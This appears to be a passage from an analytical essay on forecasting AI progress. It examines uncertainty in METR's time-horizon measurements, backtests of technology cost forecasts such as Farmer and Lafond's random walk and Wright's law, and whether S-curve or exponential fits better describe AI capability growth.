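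If the same correction from 12 hours to 7 applied to every AI, the forecast would move by less than three months. But most of these corrections affect the newest AIs much more than older ones, so they also flatten the trend. For example, a simple forecast might draw a line through just two points, a horizon of one hour in February 2025 and the horizon of Opus 4.6 a year later. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time is 3.3 months and the line reaches a work year of 2,000 hours in early 2028. If it is 7.1 hours, the doubling time is 4.2 months and the line reaches a work year around the end of 2028. If it is 5.2 hours, the lowest estimate, the line reaches a work year in the autumn of 2029.

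A line drawn through only two points exaggerates the influence of the last one. METR fits its trend to many AIs, and in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in human completion times barely changed the doubling time. The risk is greatest when someone infers a recent acceleration from one or two AIs near the limit of what the task suite can measure. The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 reduce the problem until AIs approach the limit of those too.

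### The choice of tasks

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice of analysis. His suite had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and they differed in subject and messiness as well as length. If the two-hour tasks happen to be in cybersecurity and the four-hour tasks in machine learning, an AI's horizon partly depends on which subject it is better at.

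METR's resampling intervals cover this uncertainty. They often extend a factor of two in each direction, but the one for Opus 4.6 was much wider. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives it as 5 to 66 hours, which contains all 16 estimates in the table. He concludes that nobody could tell from this result whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

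Critics had already complained that the headline numbers depend on so few tasks. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, counts 170 tasks in an earlier version of the suite. Of these, 66 were single steps that take people at most 30 seconds and seven were research problems of eight hours or more, which left 97 to cover nearly everything in between. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the AIs of 2025. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen an AI's horizon, and because their topics are public, a company could train for them without meaning to cheat.

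A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data sets. This supports the long-run trend well, since a few lucky successes can't produce six years of growth. It gives much weaker support to the horizon of any one AI, or to a doubling time based on the latest few AIs.

Resampling can show what happens if the suite contains more or fewer of the tasks METR already has, but it can't add a kind of task that METR never included.

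### When equal multiples are not equal progress

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question a different assumption. METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and let the data determine the relationship. Their simpler version replaces METR's curve with

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2(t)),

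where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It can never slope downwards, so a longer task can't become easier on average. Each AI has its own ability α, while all of them share β and f. Barry had tried splines too, but he fitted a separate one to each AI and they predicted no better than a logistic curve. Sharing one spline means that the results of all 26 AIs help to determine its shape.

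Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below the average for its length, and allows for similarities between tasks in the same family. It treats repeated attempts at a task as partly redundant, because an AI gets the same result every time on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

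Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They made 12 comparisons, using four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. One of the scores tests the horizon directly. For an 80% horizon, it adds a penalty of 0.8 for every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for every success on a longer one, so the total is lowest, on average, when the horizon is correct. Both of the new versions beat the shared-slope logistic curve in all 12 comparisons. The advantage is clearest for the AIs together, because the margins for most individual AIs are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

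The fitted spline, f, is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for an AI. An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which f equals α/β, so where f is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon.

For illustration, suppose that f rises by a quarter of a unit per doubling in the flat stretch and by a whole unit elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both 3.3 doublings, so the two advances look identical on a chart of time horizons. But the first requires α/β to rise by about 0.8, while the second requires a rise of 3.3, four times as much. The difference shows up in the success rates. Nguyen and Fithian find that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success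 at every task length.

The paper does not dispute the exponential trend. Plotting ability instead of the horizon, and rescaling it, gives points that almost coincide with METR's published horizons. METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its horizons appear to measure general ability on the suite better than they measure human time. The correction matters most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

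Extending the trend from today's 27 hours to the work-year threshold of 2,000 hours is riskier, because the suite has no tasks above 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If f has another flat stretch between 100 and 1,000 hours, horizons could rise quickly through that range without any unusual progress in AI, and if f is steep there, they could stall while ability keeps growing at the same rate.

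### The dispute over 80% horizons

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which led to a dispute about what an 80% horizon means. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the multiple is about 23.

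Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. A "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task. Its chance is 97% on an easier task that raises the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2, and 35% on a harder task that lowers them by 2. The average over the three tasks is only 71%. Success was already likely, so the easier task raises the average less than the harder one lowers it. The AI's typical 80% horizon is therefore one hour, but its marginal horizon is shorter. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

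Moss argued that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high because they are close to the typical horizon, while the marginal horizon is the useful one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than one minute, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes.

METR's side accepted Moss's preference for the marginal horizon but rejected his description of their method. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length make the curve shallower. It never calculates the average difficulty at each length, which it would need to do to measure a typical horizon. Moss conceded that he was wrong to say METR's method measures the typical effect, but he did not accept that it measures the marginal one either, and suspected that it was "something else entirely". The title of the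 updated post still says that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

The disagreement about the numbers is larger than the one about definitions. For a recent AI, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave a marginal 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and his 80% horizons for the leading AIs were about twice METR's. He suggested that Moss had mistaken errors in the experts' time estimates for real variation in difficulty. If an expert estimates one hour for a five-hour task, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap, and had already written that treating human times as exact was a weakness of his analysis.

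Nguyen and Fithian's later work is also evidence against a tenfold error. Their second version averages over variation in difficulty, as Moss recommends, yet for the strongest AIs it produces nearly the same success curves as a plain logistic fit. METR's 80% horizons may still be wrong by a factor of two, and Barry's alternative curves suggest they are too low.

Even Moss's version has a limited effect on arrival dates. He found that switching from typical to marginal horizons delays a 125-work-year horizon by 0.9 years if growth is superexponential and 1.7 years if it is exponential, because the switch lowers the whole trend without changing its slope.

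### Benchmark tasks and real work

All of these analyses use METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks, and horizons can be very different on other kinds of tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives an early example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded little more than 40% of the time.

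Until September 2026, outsiders had little data on how well AIs did at real research tasks inside the companies that build them. Naam based his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmarks and real work on figures that OpenAI and Google have published since then. Part of each gap comes from his benchmark figure, which he inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines the results of many benchmarks, and Naam uses a rule of thumb that a five-point increase doubles the 80% horizon. He estimates a real-work horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, so a 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of about 9 hours. The highest measured value he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that value reduces the gap to 15-fold, although the AIs in use by October were newer and presumably better.

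Another part of the discrepancy comes from who does the work. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates refer to their own researchers, this difference alone could reduce Naam's gaps to about three- or fourfold, which AIs would close in about seven months at the current pace. Naam is right that a tenfold allowance would not explain the whole discrepancy, but it would explain most of it on a logarithmic scale.

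OpenAI's account of its method suggests that its success rates may be too high in some ways and too low in others. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, that the times humans would need are estimates, and that OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, so those success rates overstate what the agents could do alone. But researchers also sometimes give agents vague or impossible requests, which a benchmark would exclude, and these can lower the success rates. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for this.

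Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. The published figures allow a rough check. According to OpenAI, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons:

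| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% happens to match Naam's, and the slow growth supports him, but this result depends on letting the slope of the curve change between March and October. If both months share one slope, as in the version that predicted best in Barry's tests, both horizons double about every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's current pace. The assumed slope largely determines the answer because the 80% horizon is far outside the range of these two groups of tasks. Naam's estimate uses more detailed monthly data and deserves more weight than this calculation, but it has the same weakness if few of the tasks in those data are short.

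Changes in the mix of tasks also complicate the comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average success rate can stagnate even as agents improve at every type of task, if researchers delegate more infrastructure work as they come to trust the agents. It can also rise without any improvement if researchers learn to delegate only what agents do well.

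Google's data cover only one period, as Naam notes, so they can't settle whether the gap is growing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does agree with his broader view. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and reports that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated.

More months of OpenAI's data won't show whether the gap is growing unless the tasks stay comparable. OpenAI could keep them comparable by setting aside a fixed sample of past research requests, including many that take less than an hour, and running each new agent on all of them.

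## Simple baseline models and tests against past data

Even with perfectly consistent measurements, a method that describes the past well may predict the future badly. A backtest checks for this by making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. The error is hard to judge on its own, because missing a cost by 30% after ten years would be poor for milk but excellent for memory chips. The forecaster therefore runs the same test on a simple baseline, which serves as the null hypothesis. If a more elaborate method can't beat the baseline, its added complexity hasn't improved accuracy.

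Elaborate forecasting methods sometimes do worse than simple ones. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. One of them, from the economist William Nordhaus, made cost depend on both the date and the total amount produced so far. It fitted past costs well, but its errors on later costs were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The date and total production usually rise together, so a fitting procedure can attribute changes in cost to them in many different proportions that fit past data about equally well but give different forecasts.

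### A random walk with drift

The standard baseline for technology costs comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. It generalises Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, the model is

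y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock n_t is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. For solar modules from 1980 to 2013, μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15. The price fell by about 10% in a typical year, but a 5% rise was only one standard deviation above that average.

Most people extrapolate such a trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost. This also assumes a constant rate, but it implies that costs will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, a shock is permanent, so if a shortage raises the price by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year is also 20% higher. Solar prices had risen above their trend shortly before Nagy and colleagues forecast them with a fitted line, so the forecast began with a sudden drop in the first year. Farmer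 and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

To make a forecast, they estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last costs in that window. They then add τ times the estimated drift to the latest log cost, where τ is the number of years ahead. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

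- **Future shocks.** Each of the τ shocks has variance K². They are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ.
- **A wrong drift.** The average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.

The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term would remain even with an infinitely long record. The second grows faster with the forecast horizon and exceeds the first once the horizon is longer than the record. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the typical error is 10 times K with five years of changes and 6.3 times K with twenty. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same changes, which raises the squared error relative to that estimate by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes and close to 1 for thirty-three.

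The earlier simulation of the wait for a work-year time horizon covered only part of this error. It treated the doubling time as uncertain but constant, which corresponds to the second term, and it included no shocks. Suppose that yearly shocks to the logarithm of the time horizon have a standard deviation of 0.5, between Farmer and Lafond's estimates for memory chips (0.38) and DNA sequencing (0.83). The 90% interval then widens from 14–34 months to roughly 13–37 months.

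### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including beer, milk and transistors, and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each of the remaining 53, they took every possible starting year, estimated the drift from the previous five changes in cost, and forecast the cost in every later year of the record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

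Many of the records have only 15 or 20 data points, too few to test the model on one technology at a time, but the error formula makes it possible to pool them. Dividing each error by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m puts all the errors on the same scale across technologies and forecast lengths. If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow a single known distribution. The 6,391 errors are not independent, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure as the real one, ran the same backtest on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

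The squared errors grew with τ roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as expected. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so shocks reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

n_t = v_t + θ × v_(t−1),

where the v are independent and θ is the strength of the carry-over. For long forecasts from long records, this multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The records are too short to give each technology its own θ, so all of them share one. The average of the individual estimates was 0.25, which would raise the squared error by a factor of 1.5. The value that best matched the actual errors was 0.63, which raises it by 1.9.

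Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the overall size of the errors, so that match is no evidence for the model. The match in shape is better evidence, because one value of θ had to fit 20 forecast lengths at once. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that something besides autocorrelation may be enlarging the errors, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond say they could not establish whether the model is correctly specified.

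The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. The forecast for solar modules gives a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013. It also gives a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013, compared with about 1% without the correction.

The main pattern persisted in several robustness checks. Farmer and Lafond removed a random half of the technologies, repeating this 10,000 times, and extended the longest forecast from 20 years to 73. They also gave every technology equal weight, because long records otherwise contribute far more forecasts than short ones. Making extreme shocks more likely mostly increased the errors of short forecasts, so it could not explain the discrepancy at longer ones. Beyond 11 years, progress appeared slightly slower than forecast, but few records are long enough to test this.

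When they also increased the window m from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts, so using the longest available record worked best for these technologies. METR's three doubling times from January 2026 allow a very small backtest of the same kind for AI. Projecting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes forward twelve months at each rate gives three forecasts to compare with the 27-hour horizon of November 2026.

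| Start of the window | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 33 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 83 hours |

The shortest window did worst, as the τ²/m term would suggest, but the trend from the longest window was too slow. This is only one outcome, METR measured it with a different set of tasks, and the starting level was very uncertain, so it can't establish which window is best. But it is a reason not to assume that the most recent trend is the most accurate.

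### Progress with time or with production

Moore's law makes cost depend on the date. Its main rival is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

y = y_0 + ω × x,

where ω is negative for a technology that gets cheaper with experience.

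Wright's law gave the best forecasts in the test by Nagy and colleagues, and Moore's law did slightly worse, mostly on long forecasts. A formula based only on annual production did worse on short forecasts, and one that combined annual with cumulative production did worse on long ones. But errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison between Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, using a random-walk version of each. The Wright's law forecasts used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, but they were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts.

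The solar data show why the two laws are so hard to separate. The logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, so production to date doubled every 2.2 years. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives an ω of −0.38, the same value as estimating ω directly. As long as production keeps growing at that rate, "costs fall by 11% a year" and "costs fall by 23% per doubling of production" describe the same trend.

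Cumulative production grows very steadily because summing all previous years smooths out good and bad ones. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula which implies that if annual production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about 5% of the variance of the growth rate of annual production. The historical record therefore contains few periods in which the two laws make clearly different predictions.

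Wright's law and Moore's law have different implications for policy. If subsidies doubled the growth rate of cumulative solar production, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by more than 20% a year instead of 11%, while Moore's law would predict no change in that rate. Testing this would require data on enough technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, which Nagy and colleagues note their database lacks. Lafond and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from other studies. One found Wright's law vastly superior, while in another, costs kept falling exponentially even where experience did not grow exponentially. Falling costs may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

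AI forecasters face the same choice. METR plots time horizons against the date, as in Moore's law, while the AI Futures Model relates them to effective compute, which is closer to Wright's law. Both can fit past data equally well as long as effective compute grows exponentially, but their forecasts would diverge if that growth slowed.

Using Wright's law to predict the cost in a particular year also requires a forecast of production, and researchers have begun to backtest those forecasts too. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* covers the spread of eight technologies in 39 countries. It creates and validates up to 72 projections for each technology in each country. With so many versions, the one that performs best on past data may do so partly by luck, and only further data can show whether it is better than the others.

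### Expert forecasts and energy models

Many organisations ask experts for forecasts instead of extrapolating a trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It compared experts' past forecasts, and forecasts generated from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, with actual costs in 2019.

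The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Wider ranges may partly explain the first result, since the models generally gave wider ranges than the experts in the same study's forecasts for 2030, but they can't explain the second. Studies often find that experts are overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that actual values too often fall outside experts' ranges. Experts' errors don't all go in one direction. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

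In this test, the models' median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the probable cause was structural change in the energy sector, due to widespread policies and to social and market forces. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports the researchers' caution that they could test only a few related technologies over at most ten years. The caution is justified, because even if the six results were independent and errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance 22% of the time. In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, long-range forecasts were slightly too low.

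Large models of the energy system have a much worse record on solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar investment costs between 2010 and 2020 from nine modelling teams. The projected fall in costs averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would fall by 23% at the average projected rate and by 80% at the actual rate. The teams intended their projections as scenarios, not forecasts, but governments use such models to plan climate policy.

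Many of these models already contain Wright's law. Modellers then add a floor below which costs can't fall and a limit on how fast a technology can spread, since otherwise the models may project implausibly rapid growth. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. For solar, Wright's law alone did better than a model that combined it with expert judgment about limits. The bias may persist, as *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

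Way and colleagues used Wright's law without such limits for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. In backtests, most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record is short and volatile. The team then estimated the cost of the whole energy system and found about an 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 would be cheaper than continuing to use them. The expected saving was $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%. Using Moore's law instead led to similar conclusions.

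The backtests don't fully support the 80% figure. It assumes a path of rapid deployment that the researchers chose rather than forecast. The backtests used the deployment that actually followed, so they tested only the link between deployment and cost. The researchers also picked these four technologies partly for their strong records of progress, which nobody could have known about when those records began.

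Some critics doubt that such trends can continue. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that solar prices could stop falling as producers run short of key materials, and a jump in the cost of polysilicon did push them up in early 2021. He also said that experts can be biased toward predicting too small a fall, because they risk ridicule for predicting an 80% drop in ten years even though solar had already achieved one. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that methods for projecting costs have surprisingly little connection to research on how innovation happens. Farmer and Lafond accept that theories of why some technologies improve faster than others should eventually produce better forecasts, and offer their model as a benchmark for those forecasts to beat.

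### Technologies and periods that the tests leave out

Farmer and Lafond selected their data mainly by availability, and people are more likely to keep long cost records for products that succeed. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Many of those records come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the oil shock of 1973. The 13 technologies the researchers removed include nuclear power, whose costs rose. The researchers chose which to remove using the complete records, which a forecaster partway through the period would not have had. The published errors therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and probably understate the errors for a technology whose future is still unknown.

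Past errors may also be a poor guide after conditions change. The 53 records contain several breaks in trend, so the pooled errors allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency. After a larger break, the forecaster has to decide whether to discard the older data. *From Sputnik to Starship* applies Wright's law to space launches, where a statistical test suggests that costs have fallen faster with experience since 2010. Its central forecast assumes that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average from 2010 to 2025. On that assumption, it predicts that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. Starting in 2010 leaves only 15 years of data for a forecast 15 years ahead, and the two terms of the error formula are equal when those periods are the same length. The study also tries windows of 10 and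 30 years.

AI time horizons are well outside the range of these tests. The fastest drift in Farmer and Lafond's data was 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale, for DNA sequencing, while a doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a drift of 2.3. They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, so error ranges based on slower technologies would probably be too narrow for an AI forecast.

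*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to forecast costs for a new technology that has no cost record. Researchers ask experts how complex the technology is and how much each installation needs customising, then use the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. When the method's developers checked it on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. A forecaster still has to decide which experience to count. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, equally defensible assumptions about how experience spreads between regions and designs lead to materially different costs, even with the same rate of learning.

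Comparisons are even harder to find for AI that automates its own research. A backtest can check the time-horizon trend that goes into the AI Futures Model, as in the small test above, but not the model's later stages, because no company has yet fully automated AI research and no earlier technology did its own research and development.

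## Rival growth curves that fit the same data

The random walk with drift assumes that a technology keeps improving at the same average rate. Many critics of AI forecasts reject that assumption, some because they expect progress to level off and others because they expect it to speed up. Both groups can draw curves that fit METR's recent measurements about as well as an exponential does. The forecasts from these curves differ by years, and some of the curves never reach the threshold.

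### Three shapes of growth

The shapes differ in what happens to the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time, as the level h rises.

| Shape | Growth rate | Level at time t | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r | h0 × e^(rt) | Constant |
| Superexponential (hyperbolic) | r × h/h0 | h0/(1 − rt) | Halves with every doubling |
| S-curve (logistic) | r × (1 − h/K) | K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Lengthens as h nears K |

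For the exponential, r is 0.69 divided by the doubling time. K is the ceiling of the S-curve, and m is the date of its inflection point, when the level gains the most per month. On a logistic curve, the level at that date is half the ceiling.

The hyperbola is an extreme case of superexponential growth. If its first doubling took 3.6 months, the next would take 1.8 months, and the level would become infinite 7.2 months after the start. A milder form of superexponential growth adds a term in t² to the logarithm of h, so growth keeps accelerating but the level stays finite. The AI 2027 timelines model used a form in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before.

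METR compared straight-line, hyperbolic and exponential fits for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential was much the best. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, a reply to someone who had fitted a hyperbola with an approaching singularity, reached the same result for that curve. A commenter there described a way to relate the shapes to each other. Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on the current level, and approximate it by

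dh/dt = a × h + b × h².

If a technology's level h grows at the rate a × h + b × h², with a positive, the sign of b determines the shape of the curve. Growth is exponential if b is zero and logistic, with a ceiling at −a/b, if b is negative. If b is positive, h reaches infinity in finite time. Forecasting whether AI progress will level off or explode therefore requires the sign of b, which is hard to estimate from early data because the b × h² term is tiny while h is far below the ceiling.

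### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Long before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K × e^(r(t − m)). Dividing E by the logistic formula gives the factor by which the exponential exceeds the S-curve:

E/h = 1 + e^(r(t − m)) = 1/(1 − h/K).

The table gives this factor at several points, with an early doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by S-curve | Months from the inflection point |
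|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11 before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 6 before |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 4 | 6 after |
| 90% | 10 | 11 after |

Even at the inflection point, the gap between the curves is no larger than METR's usual factor-of-two error for one AI. Combining measurements of many AIs reduces the random error. But a forecaster has to estimate the early growth rate from the same data, and an exponential with a slightly lower rate will hide part of the gap. About a year after the inflection point, the gap is too large to miss.

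The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Rearranging the formula gives 1/h = 1/E + 1/K. When the exponential has reached 5 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is at 4.76 hours and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours is at almost exactly 5. Raising the ceiling by a factor of 100 therefore changes the curve by only about 5% at that point. One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve is that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

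### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve anyway. They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their argument has four steps:

1. A logistic curve fits these horizons better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.
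2. The inflection point of that curve is 6 June 2025, so growth was already slowing when they published in February 2026.
3. Two technologies explain the pattern. Base models improved as companies added data and computing power, then levelled off. Training models to reason step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, produced a second wave of progress that will level off too.
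4. Unless another breakthrough of the same size arrives, AI capabilities will reach a plateau.

The S-curve's better fit is weak evidence for it, partly because it has three parameters and the exponential has two. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so when both are fitted to the same data by minimising the same error, the best S-curve can't fit worse than the best exponential. The researchers acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, which they consider unavoidable with so few models.

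The two curves also minimise different errors. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself. The researchers scored both curves on errors in the horizon itself, and the scores appear to be in minutes squared, judging by the size of the horizons.

| Curve | Criterion for the fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
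| Single S-curve | Errors in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Errors in the logarithm | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two S-curves, multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| Two splines, multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials, multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows that these scores reveal little about the shape of growth. The model with two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a special case, so it could have matched or beaten METR's score. It scored eight times worse because its fit maximised a different quantity. Ge and colleagues themselves say that comparing the curves this way is unfair.

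Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest AIs nearly all the influence over the fitted curve. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on METR's original suite. A curve that put it at 16 minutes would be wrong by a factor of three but would add only about 110 to the sum of squared errors. Putting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 190 minutes instead of 173, an error of 10%, would add about 290. The S-curve therefore mostly reflects the AIs of 2024 and 2025, and growth in the five years before has little effect on it. Forecasters usually take logarithms to avoid this, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does with the same horizons.

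A typical error of 5 minutes is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. When METR first evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and described the result as on trend. A range that wide is compatible with both a bending curve and an unbending one.

### Two technologies multiplied together

The explanation in terms of base models and reasoning deserves separate consideration, because a good mechanism could justify a curve that the data alone can't. Ge and colleagues write the horizon as

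h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d)),

where d is the release date, b is the quality of base models, r is the quality of reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 set their weights. For AIs without reasoning, the term in r is zero. When both b and r are S-curves, the fit puts the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after publication.

Multiplying the two is plausible, since reasoning is useless without a good base model and makes a good one much better. But the data contain little information about base models after 2024, because nearly all the later models on the list can reason. The levelling-off of base models therefore has to be inferred from the combined results.

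The researchers also prove a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. In between, its growth rate is approximately proportional to the number of inflection points still ahead. With three technologies, growth would slow to two-thirds of its original rate after the first inflection point and one-third after the second. The researchers acknowledge this decline, but METR's measured doubling times have become shorter, which the theorem can't explain unless later technologies are steeper or new ones keep appearing. The fitted version allows reasoning to be steeper.

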